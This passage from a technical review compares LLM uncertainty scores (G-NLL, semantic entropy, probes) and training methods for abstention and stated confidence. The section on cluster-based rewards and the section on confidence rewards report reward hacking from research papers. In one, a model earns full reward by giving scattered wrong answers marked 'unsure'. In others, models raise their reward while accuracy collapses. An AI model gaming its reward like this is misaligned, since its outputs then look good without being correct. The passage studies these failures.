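The probability of the greedy answer ranks questions exactly as G-NLL does, so the table is also an independent test of G-NLL. G-NLL scores four points higher than semantic entropy on TriviaQA, two points lower on NQ, and about the same on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. Averaging over tokens lowers the score by about three points on two of the datasets. Adding up the probabilities of tokens with the same meaning raises the NQ score by four points, mostly because of the vocabulary clusters. Without prefix matching, the NQ score is still 0.791.

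In this comparison, Cao and colleagues computed semantic entropy from only five answers per question, sampled at temperature 0.5, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used ten at temperature 1. In Ciosek and colleagues' experiments, increasing the samples from five to eight raised the frequency estimate's AUROC by two to four points. More samples might therefore remove most of the clustering method's lead over semantic entropy on NQ and WebQuestions, but probably not its six-point lead on TriviaQA.

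Even with this small budget, semantic entropy added between 187% and 480% to the time needed to generate the answers. Semantic Token Clustering ran on a CPU and took on average 98% less time than claim-conditioned probability. Preparing the clusters took between 48 seconds and 34 minutes per model, so anyone with a model's weights can use the method with very little computation. Paid interfaces don't expose the vectors that the clustering needs, but G-NLL still works if the interface returns the probabilities of the generated tokens.

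FLUE's results varied widely by dataset and model. It beat semantic entropy by two to five points on TriviaQA, NQ and SQuAD, but lost by ten points on SVAMP and six on BioASQ. On Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model tested, its mean AUROC was 0.635, against 0.805 for semantic entropy. Gao and colleagues say the method adds no inference overhead because it needs no additional pass, but it has to convert the output of every selected layer into token scores. For Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, each conversion takes roughly 7% as much computation as the model's normal pass for one token.

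Ostmeier and colleagues leave semantic entropy out of their main comparison because it requires generating additional answers. Among scores that need neither training nor additional answers, the mean attention spread did best, at 0.736. A similarity score computed from attention reached 0.685, the model's stated confidence 0.655, and next-token entropy 0.646. Of the five models, attention spread led on the three Qwen3 models, but next-token entropy did better on Llama 3.1 8B, and a measure of how information moves between layers did better on Gemma 4 12B.

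Villani and colleagues ran 80 experiments on ten models and eight datasets. They report that the Calibrated Entropy Score was the best of the single-pass methods that use only output probabilities, and that its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that sample several answers. With this many experiments, a large difference in accuracy is unlikely, but the result doesn't prove that the methods are equally accurate.

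None of these experiments measured how closely a score follows semantic entropy. The two can differ because most single-answer scores describe one answer, while semantic entropy describes the question. If a model answers "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time, semantic entropy is 0.50 whichever answer the user sees. G-NLL would be 0.22 for "Canberra" and 1.61 for "Sydney" if it were computed for each. The difference between the two scores helps to detect errors.

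Aichberger and colleagues and Cao and colleagues already computed both kinds of score for the same questions, so they could test the agreement directly by reporting the rank correlation between the scores, without generating new answers. Comparing the correlation for one-word answers with the correlation for sentences would show how much paraphrasing weakens the agreement.

### How answer length and the choice of judge affect the ranking

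A method's AUROC also depends on how answers are judged correct. Aichberger and colleagues label short answers in two ways, by word overlap with the reference and with Llama 3.1 70B as a judge. G-NLL's mean AUROC over the six models is 0.826 with word overlap and 0.720 with the judge. The questions, answers and uncertainty scores are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the labels.

Grading answers by word overlap can favour uncertainty scores that increase with length. If the reference is "Portugal" and the model answers "Fado is the national music of Portugal", only one word matches. The overlap score is 0.29 after the article is removed, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the answer counts as wrong. The extra words also raise G-NLL, so it gets credit for detecting an error even though the answer is correct.

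In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a researcher could improve an uncertainty score's ranking by choosing the correctness measure. They ranked 14 scores on a range of question-answering tests and counted how often each was in the top three, then counted again using the correctness measure that most favoured each score.

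| Score | Average of several judge models | Most favourable measure |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |

Three of the four people who wrote this study also developed G-NLL, which makes its result for G-NLL more credible. Answer length, which uses no probabilities, ranks in the top three more often than unnormalised semantic entropy. A paper that reports a new score should therefore also report the AUROC of length alone on the same questions. Attention spread and the Calibrated Entropy Score need this check too. The maximum spread of attention over *n* tokens is 1 − 1/*n*, which increases with the length of the text.

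Judge errors that have nothing to do with the answers do less harm. If a judge flips each label at random with probability *p*, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured score is on average

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - 2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers one method's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.74 and another's from 0.75 to 0.70, so their order stays the same. Systematic errors, such as a bias against long answers, can change the order.

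They recommend computing the AUROC with several judge models and prompts, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's score could reach 0.04. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten helped little. Since a judge's mistakes affect all the methods in a comparison, the difference between two methods is more stable than either score. Even so, a lead of one or two points from a single judge is weak evidence that one method is better.

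Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues used code that has to pass unit tests and texts that have to meet formal constraints. They combined the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, by treating each comparison of two methods on one dataset and model as a game. No method did best everywhere. G-NLL did well on code, where the outputs are long, and length normalisation lowered the ratings on every kind of task except a test of whether scores rise when the words of the supplied passage are shuffled.

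### Controls from a study of routing

A score can also predict errors merely because it reflects how hard a question looks. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) found this in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, when they tested whether a small model's uncertainty could be used to decide when to pass a question to a larger one. On arithmetic problems they generated, semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers and an entailment model, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, both of which a short program can read from the question, predicted them about as well, with AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830.

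GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, gave the opposite result. With a Gemma 3 model of 1 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 over 250 problems. Pishehvar and colleagues measured difficulty by counting the calculation steps in each reference solution. This count had an AUROC of only 0.649, even though it uses information from the answer. On a separate set of 150 problems, the AUROC was 0.863 for semantic entropy and 0.621 for the step count. Semantic entropy had a similar AUROC on the two benchmarks, so only the difficulty control shows that it added information on GSM8K.

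The study also included a single-answer score, the average log-probability per token of one answer from the largest cluster. On GSM8K its AUROC was 0.647, 22 points below semantic entropy. On the generated arithmetic problems its AUROC was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. One likely reason is that the answers included written reasoning, so the log-probability depended mostly on how predictable that reasoning was. For semantic entropy, Pishehvar and colleagues extracted the final answers before clustering them. They didn't test G-NLL, which uses the greedy answer's total log-likelihood and might do better. But good results on short trivia answers are not enough reason to expect good results on reasoning.

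A score's performance also depends on what it is used to predict. Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors at 0.871, but it predicted whether the larger model would correct them at only 0.734. Flagging a question that both models get wrong counts as a correct warning in the first test but as a needless escalation in the second. Pishehvar and colleagues also advise checking, before testing any score, how much a perfect router could gain. On the generated arithmetic problems, a perfect router would have been only 2.1 percentage points more accurate than always using the large model, compared with 8.8 on GSM8K.

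Sampling can cancel the savings from routing questions between a small and a large model. Suppose the small model gives *k* answers per question, a share *r* of questions is passed to the large model, and one answer from the large model costs γ times as much as one from the small model. Measured in small-model answers, routing costs *k* + *r*γ per question, and always using the large model costs γ. With ten samples, 56% of questions passed on, and γ = 12, routing costs 16.7 instead of 12. Five samples brought the cost below 12, with an AUROC for errors of 0.865, compared with 0.862 for ten. With three samples, the AUROC fell to 0.791.

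A score from one answer would reduce the cost to 7.7 units at the same escalation rate. The log-probability also performed closer to semantic entropy at predicting whether the large model would correct an error than at predicting errors. It scored 0.658 against semantic entropy's 0.630 with three samples, and 0.632 against 0.693 with five. Pishehvar and colleagues found that repeating a ten-sample run could shift this kind of score by 0.05, so neither difference is large enough to show which method is better.

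## What happens when the language model itself is trained on sampled uncertainty targets?

A probe leaves the language model unchanged, so a bad training label can only make the probe's score worse. Developers can also fine-tune the language model itself on sampled targets, so that it declines uncertain questions or states its confidence. Errors in the targets then change the answers users receive.

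### Relabelling uncertain questions

Tjandra and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct to abstain. If a training question's semantic entropy was above a threshold, they replaced the answer with "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, they kept the model's own low-temperature answer, whether or not it was right. They then trained the model to reproduce these answers, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning of a small set of added weights.

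The baselines are two versions of an earlier method. R-Tuning uses correctness labels and substitutes "I don't know" wherever the model's answer was wrong. R-Tuning-U needs no reference answers, but it measures entropy over strings instead of meanings.

Accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer is a poor score for abstention, because a model could reach 70% by answering ten easy questions and refusing everything else. Tjandra and colleagues therefore introduce the accuracy-engagement distance (AED). For *D* questions, of which the model answers *C* correctly and *I* incorrectly, it is

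$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D - C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

A lower AED is better, with 0 meaning that every answer is right and 1 that every answer is wrong. The paper's text reverses this, but its formula and results do not. On 2,500 questions, a model that answers everything with 70% accuracy has an AED of 0.30. If fine-tuning leaves it answering only ten, seven of them correctly, its accuracy is still 70% but its AED rises to 0.71.

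For a model that always answers, the AED equals the error rate. Perfect abstention would remove every wrong answer and keep every right one, which would divide the AED by √2. Abstention alone can therefore lower the AED by at most 29%.

The measure also implies a rule for when to answer. Let *i* be the share of questions answered wrongly and *m* the share either answered wrongly or declined. Answering one more question lowers the AED if the chance of being right is above *i*/(*i* + *m*). This threshold is 50% for a model that never declines, but only 33% for a model with *i* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.4. A medical service would probably set a much higher threshold.

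The table gives the average AED for each kind of training label.

| Training labels | Long answers, same dataset | Long answers, new dataset | Short answers, same dataset | Short answers, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3 70B as entailment model | 0.364 | 0.406 | 0.428 | 0.473 |
| Semantic entropy, DeBERTa as entailment model | 0.411 | 0.432 | 0.427 | 0.482 |
| Correctness (R-Tuning) | 0.399 | 0.438 | 0.469 | 0.508 |
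| Entropy over strings (R-Tuning-U) | 0.521 | 0.541 | 0.438 | 0.485 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.380 | 0.425 | 0.467 | 0.525 |

The paper's headline figure is a 30.1% reduction in AED for long answers, from 0.521 with string entropy to 0.364. The reduction is about 9% compared with correctness labels and 4% with no fine-tuning. The paper's introduction calls the 30.1% a reduction in hallucination rates, but the AED also counts refusals.

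String entropy probably does badly on long answers because ten sampled sentences are rarely identical. If all ten differ, the entropy is 2.30, which is above the highest threshold tested (2.25), so the training answer is always "I don't know". On BioASQ, the model trained this way had an AED of 0.654, not far from the 0.71 of a model that refuses everything.

DeBERTa, the entailment model that takes less compute, seems to cause a milder form of the same problem. Fine-tuning with it made the model worse on long answers (0.411, compared with 0.380 before), mostly on BioASQ (0.438 compared with 0.354) and on a mixture of datasets that included it (0.421 compared with 0.328). If DeBERTa fails to detect that several sentences agree, the model learns to refuse a question it could answer. The choice of entailment model made little difference for short answers.

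The scores on the same dataset favour the entropy methods, because Tjandra and colleagues chose each entropy method's threshold using the validation questions they also scored it on, while R-Tuning has no threshold to choose. The tests on new datasets avoid this problem, and there the semantic entropy labels from the 70B model still beat correctness labels by about 7% for both answer lengths.

Fine-tuning on even the best labels achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The original model had an AED of 0.380 on long answers when it answered every question, and perfect abstention would have reduced this to 0.269. Fine-tuning with the 70B model's labels achieved 14% of that reduction, and 28% of the corresponding reduction for short answers. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that they used too few trainable weights and examples, because the models couldn't fit all their training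 labels.

How much abstention training helps also depends on how much the model already knows. For long answers on TriviaQA, fine-tuning on another dataset with the 70B model's labels worsened the AED from the original model's 0.192 to between 0.210 and 0.223. On SQuAD, where the original model got more than half the questions wrong, the same kind of training improved the AED from 0.583 to between 0.531 and 0.541.

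A later comparison was less favourable to semantic entropy. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) repeated both kinds of training on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using fill-in-the-blank questions from the Pararel dataset. Its reliability score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering questions the model got right before training and one for declining those it got wrong.

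Models trained on semantic entropy labels had a lower reliability score than models trained on correctness labels in six of eight comparisons. Both kinds of label made the models refuse far too often on new datasets. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B answered 68.4% of questions correctly before training, 26.3% after training on correctness labels and 24.0% after training on semantic entropy labels.

An and Xu used these methods as baselines, so they had less reason to tune them than to tune their own method. They also clustered answers with a DeBERTa model and trained on one narrow dataset. Still, their results make it doubtful that semantic entropy is generally the better label for abstention training.

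### Putting sampled agreement into words

A model can also state a confidence with each answer and let the user decide whether to rely on it. Sampling supplies the training target for that confidence. If eight of ten sampled answers agree, the model could learn to give that answer with a confidence of 80%. After training, it would need only one response to do so. But answers that eight of ten samples agree on may be right far less than 80% of the time.

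In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use correctness labels to correct for this. They sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 multiple-choice questions and compute the share of samples that give each answer. They then fit a curve that converts each share into the probability that the answer is correct, and divide these probabilities into five bins, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They fine-tune the model to give an answer followed by its confidence label. The training data includes the correct answers and at most one incorrect answer per question, so the correctness labels also affect which answers the model learns to give.

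| Model and dataset | Stated confidence, one response | Semantic entropy, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.646 |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.603 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.601 |

The stated confidence has the higher AUROC in all four cases. Hager and colleagues also put the semantic entropy scores into five bins, which probably lowered the scores' AUROC somewhat. The training also seems to have affected the answers. On MMLU, the fine-tuned Llama model got 53.2% of questions right, while the original model got 61.3% when prompted for an answer and a confidence.

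Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used a similar design with ten samples per question. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give their most common answer and a numerical confidence. The target confidence was the average accuracy on all questions with the same level of agreement among samples, plus a little noise. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement of eight in ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.

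On new questions from the training datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 on average, and its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) fell by 0.57. Its accuracy hardly changed. The fall in calibration error may be larger than it would be in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions with perfect agreement from the training and test sets. This raised the share of questions that the model got wrong, and before training, the model was confident about nearly everything.

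In an ablation, Steyvers and colleagues used the raw agreement as the target, without the correctness labels. AUROC was about the same, but calibration error was 0.27 higher. Agreement was therefore enough to teach the model which answers were more likely to be right, but turning its confidence into a realistic probability required the correctness labels. Few labels may be enough for this, because ten samples allow at most 11 levels of agreement, and 50 labelled questions per level would give each level's average a standard error of about 0.07 or less.

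Hager and colleagues found a larger effect when they left out the correction, with the AUROC of Llama 3.2 3B on SocialIQA falling from 0.784 to 0.680. Their use of five confidence bins may explain the difference. The correction is an increasing curve, so it cannot reverse the order of two answers and has little effect on AUROC when the model can state any percentage. With fixed bins, raw agreement may put too many answers in "very high confidence", and the correction can spread them out.

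Steyvers and colleagues taught a fairly narrow skill. Training on three datasets raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, AUROC improved but calibration error worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. Learning to state a confidence also didn't help the model choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, or vice versa. Training on both tasks raised the average AUROC of stated confidence on new subjects by a further 0.03 for both language models.

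Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, do without correctness labels altogether. They ask the model whether each sampled answer is correct and take the probability of "Yes" as its initial confidence *c*. The training target for an answer *y* is its share of the total confidence:

$$\text{target}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

If three solutions reach 15 with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one reaches 12 with 0.6, the target for 15 is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. Training moves the probability of "Yes" towards the target. It also teaches the model to reproduce the solutions with high targets, so that its reasoning doesn't get worse.

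Across three models and six datasets, calibration error fell in all 18 cases, but AUROC also fell in five. Some of the gain in calibration came from correcting an unusual starting point. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B had 89% accuracy on GSM8K and a calibration error of 87 percentage points, which is possible only if it gave "Yes" a very low probability for nearly every right answer. It may simply have been more likely to start its reply with another word.

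Huang and colleagues then used the confidence scores to weight a vote among 16 sampled solutions. For Llama 3.1 8B on MathQA, the weighted vote was right on 83.6% of problems and the unweighted vote on 81.0%. Weighting the vote with confidence scores from the model before this training gave 83.4%, so the training accounted for only 0.2 points of the 2.6-point improvement.

Without correctness labels, this method also reinforces consistent errors. If a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital, the target confidence is 1, and the model learns to reproduce that answer. In the designs of Hager, Steyvers and their colleagues, correctness labels lower the average confidence for a given level of agreement, but Sydney still gets the same confidence as a correct answer with perfect agreement.

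### When nearly every label is the same

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this kind of training on Gemma 3 4B and registered the protocol before collecting evaluation data. The original model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

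The registered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. It kept 1,107 questions, and the model had answered 963 of them (87%) correctly in all ten samples, so those had a target of 95%. A model can fit such data well by stating 95% every time.

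Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised AUROC to 0.774. A control with the same confidence targets assigned to random questions reached only 0.501, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format. Because Cacioli made this change after seeing the first result, the improvement needs replication. The model also almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77.1% of questions when it stated 95% and on 22.3% when it stated 5%. This reflects the training labels, 85% of which were at either end of the scale.

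Each target is the share of ten sampled answers that are correct. Computing it requires reference answers, even though Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own sampling distribution and not from an external source of correct answers. The ten-sample score had an AUROC of 0.999 because it already included information about which answers were correct.

Linear probes on the original model were a better way to use these labels than fine-tuning. A probe on the last layer reached 0.805, and one on a middle layer reached 0.837. The probes also left the model's answers unchanged, whereas fine-tuning without the filter still cut accuracy to 49.7%.

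### Rewards computed from semantic clusters

Supervised fine-tuning uses labels computed before training begins, but reinforcement learning can compute them from the answers the model generates during training. An and Xu do this with GRPO, which already samples a group of answers to each question.

In the FiSCoRe method, the model gives an answer and then states "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as abstaining. FiSCoRe samples ten responses to each question and groups the answers into semantic clusters. A response earns the confidence reward if it states "sure" and its answer is in a cluster of at least five, or if it states "unsure" and its answer is in a smaller cluster.

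If ten responses form clusters of six, three and one, the six in the largest cluster should state "sure" and the other four "unsure". Semantic entropy would give all ten the same value. Oddly, if five responses answer "Sydney" and five "Canberra", the rule means that all ten should state "sure".

The table gives the reliability score for Llama 3 8B after training on Pararel.

| Method | Pararel | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ |
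|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correctness labels | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning on semantic entropy labels | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| GRPO with semantic entropy labels | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| FiSCoRe | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

With both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, FiSCoRe did best on all three new datasets, but fine-tuning on correctness labels did better on Pararel. An and Xu attribute FiSCoRe's lead over GRPO with semantic entropy labels to its finer-grained reward. But FiSCoRe also rewards correct answers, and An and Xu mention no such reward for the GRPO method, so some of the lead could come from the reference answers.

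The correctness reward is essential to FiSCoRe. When An and Xu removed it, the model abstained on almost every question. Sampled agreement is a poor reward by itself because the model controls the samples. It can earn the full confidence reward by giving ten different wrong answers and stating "unsure" each time, because every cluster is then small.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, do without a stated confidence. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), trains the model so that its right answers agree with one another and its wrong answers don't. Semantic entropy should then be a better guide to errors. For sampled answer *j*, let *Q*ⱼ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *p̂*ⱼ be the share of the other answers in the group that agree with it. The reward is

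$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\,\bigl[Q_j\,\hat p_j + (1 - Q_j)(1 - \hat p_j)\bigr]$$

where λ sets the weight of the semantic term. Suppose four of eight answers to the question about Australia's capital are "Canberra", three are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne".

| Answer | Share of others that agree | Semantic term | Total reward with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.21 |
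| Sydney (wrong) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne (wrong) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The semantic term alone would reward the wrong answers more than the right one. Yu and colleagues prove that the term doesn't directly reward a change from wrong to right answers, so they combine it with the correctness reward. They start with λ below 1 and raise it above 1 as right answers become more common.

A high λ can still discourage rare right answers. If only one of eight answers is right, it earns a reward of 1 because no other answer agrees with it, while a wrong answer that appears only once earns λ. This may partly explain why CSR raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA, the training dataset, from 18.8% to 27.0%, while the correctness reward alone raised it to 30.8%.

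Yu and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions and tested on four datasets. They convert semantic entropy to a confidence with exp(−*SE*), so an entropy of 0.90 becomes a confidence of 0.41. The table gives averages over the four datasets for the original model, the model trained with the correctness reward alone, and the model trained with CSR.

| Model | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
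| Llama | 0.173 / 0.186 / 0.108 | 0.747 / 0.767 / 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 / 0.258 / 0.111 | 0.788 / 0.782 / 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 / 0.206 / 0.130 | 0.743 / 0.748 / 0.805 |

The correctness reward alone did little to improve either measure, while CSR improved both for all three models. However, computing the confidence still requires several samples for every question. For Mistral, Rewarding Doubt, which trains the model to state its confidence, reached almost the same averages as CSR (0.133 and 0.802), but its accuracy was much lower, at 54.9% on TriviaQA compared with 67.0% for CSR.

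CSR is the only method here that directly penalises wrong answers for agreeing, but it can't correct an error that every sampled answer shares. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so if all eight answers are "Sydney", they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. FiSCoRe has the same limitation when all ten responses give the same wrong answer and state "sure".

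### When the targets go stale

Sampled targets describe the model that produced the samples, and training changes that model. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.67. Fine-tuning on its most common answer might raise Canberra's share to 95% and lower the entropy to 0.20. If the model had also learned to state a confidence of 60%, that number would no longer match how often it answers "Canberra".

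A target based on accuracy can stay valid for longer. The model would have answered "Canberra" at low temperature before and after this change, so a label for whether that answer is right would still apply. Training hardly changed the accuracy of Steyvers and colleagues' models, so their targets probably remained fairly accurate. In Cacioli's two experiments, accuracy on new questions fell by about 7.5 percentage points, so some of the targets had probably become too high by the end of training.

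Labels can also become too pessimistic. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with Llama, the correctness reward raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 12 percentage points. Applying abstention labels computed before that training would have taught the model to refuse some questions it had just learned to answer. CSR can also make old labels wrong because it teaches the model to vary its wrong answers, so a question with low semantic entropy before training may have high semantic entropy afterwards.

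Recomputing the labels after abstention training can make uncertain questions look certain. If the training works, the model answers "I don't know" in all ten samples for a question that used to have high semantic entropy. Those ten responses form one cluster, so the new entropy is zero. To avoid this, developers have to exclude refusals from the clusters or prompt the model for its best guess. Neither option fully recovers the original measure, because excluding refusals leaves few answers to compare, and forced guesses may be distributed differently from ordinary answers.

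FiSCoRe and CSR avoid stale labels by clustering new answers throughout training, which requires many more comparisons than labelling a fixed dataset once. Clustering during training also lets the model raise its reward by changing how much its answers agree, as An and Xu's experiment without a correctness reward showed. With fixed labels, changing the answers doesn't change the target. A compromise is to compute labels in rounds, keeping them fixed during each round and sampling again before the next. To decide when to start a new round, developers could sample new answers to a few hundred training questions and check how many questions have crossed the entropy threshold.

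## Can training use a cheap proxy instead of sampled targets?

A proxy can supply training labels or a reward. Developers could use a probe to label questions for which no answers have been sampled, which would give them more labels when they can only sample a little. They could also reward a model for giving confident answers, but this tends to raise accuracy at first and then destroy it. Another option is to use a probe's score as the reward. This worked in a 2026 experiment on false statements, although the probes were trained on fact-checking labels, not semantic entropy.

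### Letting a probe label more questions

A developer could sample ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, train a semantic entropy probe on them, and run the probe on a much larger set of questions. The probe's outputs could then serve as labels for fine-tuning the language model, for instance to teach it to abstain. Kossen and colleagues propose something similar as future work, which is to train probes on much more unlabelled text, with labels that still come from sampling. They don't test this proposal or the use of a probe's outputs as labels.

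Kossen and colleagues' probes have AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95. At an AUROC of 0.83, roughly 25% of a probe's labels would be wrong. This estimate assumes that half the questions have high entropy, that the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the high- and low-entropy groups, and that the threshold is halfway between the curves.

Wrong labels hide real differences between questions. Say that semantic entropy is high for 80% of questions about obscure people and 30% of questions about famous ones. If the probe mislabels a random 25% of each group, it marks 65% and 40% as high, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 25. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting half the gap equally reliably takes four times as many labels. For an error rate of ε, the multiplier is roughly

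$$\frac{1}{(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2}$$

| Probe's AUROC | Wrong labels | Probe labels needed per sampled label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12% | 1.8 |
| 0.83 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 36% | 12 |

Matching 10,000 sampled labels would therefore take about 40,000 labels from a probe with an AUROC of 0.83. Whether this saves computation depends on the length of the answers. With prompts of 100 tokens and answers of 10, sampling ten answers to each of 10,000 questions takes 2 million tokens if the software processes each prompt once. Running the probe on 40,000 prompts takes 4 million, plus 0.4 million for the 2,000 sampled questions, but still avoids at least 144,000 entailment calls. If each answer includes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, sampling takes 101 million tokens and using the probe takes about 24 million. However, fine-tuning on the probe's labels requires processing four times as many examples, and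 probes that read only the prompt have had less success with reasoning.

The developer could also keep only the probe's high-confidence labels. Under the same assumptions, keeping the 42% with the most extreme scores lowers the error rate from 25% to 11%. Fine-tuning then needs about 1.7 probe labels to match one sampled label, instead of four, but the probe still has to score nearly four prompts to produce those 1.7 labels.

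All of this assumes that the probe's errors are random, which is optimistic. If a probe gives every yes-no question a low score, it mislabels all the yes-no questions on which the model is guessing, and adding prompts repeats the mistake. The fine-tuned model can learn to score yes-no questions in exactly the same way, because it computes the same hidden states that the probe takes as input. Training a second linear probe on those hidden states with the first probe's labels achieves nothing, because the best fit is the first probe.

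Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be more accurate than the ten-sample labels they contradict, because a probe trained on many questions can smooth out chance errors in those labels. This may have happened with the student models of Phillips and colleagues. A direct test would fine-tune one model on 10,000 sampled labels, a second on 2,000 sampled labels, and a third on those 2,000 plus 40,000 probe labels. If the third model abstained no better than the second, the probe labels would have added nothing.

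### Rewarding a model for confidence

Reinforcement learning can use a score from a single answer as its reward, without labels. One such score is self-certainty, which *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the tokens in the answer. It is zero when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, and it has no upper limit. Entropy minimisation similarly rewards low token entropy.

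Other methods reward agreement between sampled answers. TTRL gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. EMPO groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer with its group's share of the samples. If ten answers form groups of six, three and one, each answer in those groups gets 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1 respectively. Grouping by meaning lets EMPO work on open-ended answers as well as numbers. Both methods favour the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

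In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on competition mathematics with several of these rewards, but not EMPO. The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Reward | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Self-certainty | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
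| Agreement with the most common answer | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement with the reference answer | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

On the two Qwen models, training with self-certainty produced about nine tenths of the gain from training with verified answers. On Llama it produced less than a tenth, while training with agreement between samples produced more than four fifths. With GRPO, self-certainty saves little computation when the answers are numbers, but more when comparing them requires an entailment model.

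The table shows each model at the checkpoint (saved version) where Lu and colleagues measured its highest validation accuracy. Finding that checkpoint requires reference answers, which the reward was supposed to make unnecessary. Without them, a developer might train for too long. For example, between steps 30 and 80, Qwen3 1.7B's self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero.

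Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reported the same pattern in *No Free Lunch*. They trained base models using self-certainty and two entropy measures as rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually falling below its starting level, although Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better, such as giving the answer in the requested format, and models that were already instruction-tuned gained little. Training thus seems to have improved how the models presented answers they could already produce.

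Rewarding agreement between samples delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B Base with five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. The model rewarded for agreement initially matched or beat one trained on reference answers, but then its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

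How the model collapses depends on the reward formula. When He and colleagues rewarded the probability of the whole answer, the answers became very short, because short answers tend to score higher. When they rewarded low average entropy, the model repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that an entropy reward made Qwen2.5 1.5B produce the same character for every prompt. Rewarding self-certainty avoided this in the same test, but *Two is better than one* (2026) found that it can also cause collapse, reducing a model's answers to templates of about 100 tokens.

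### Why a good measure can be a bad objective

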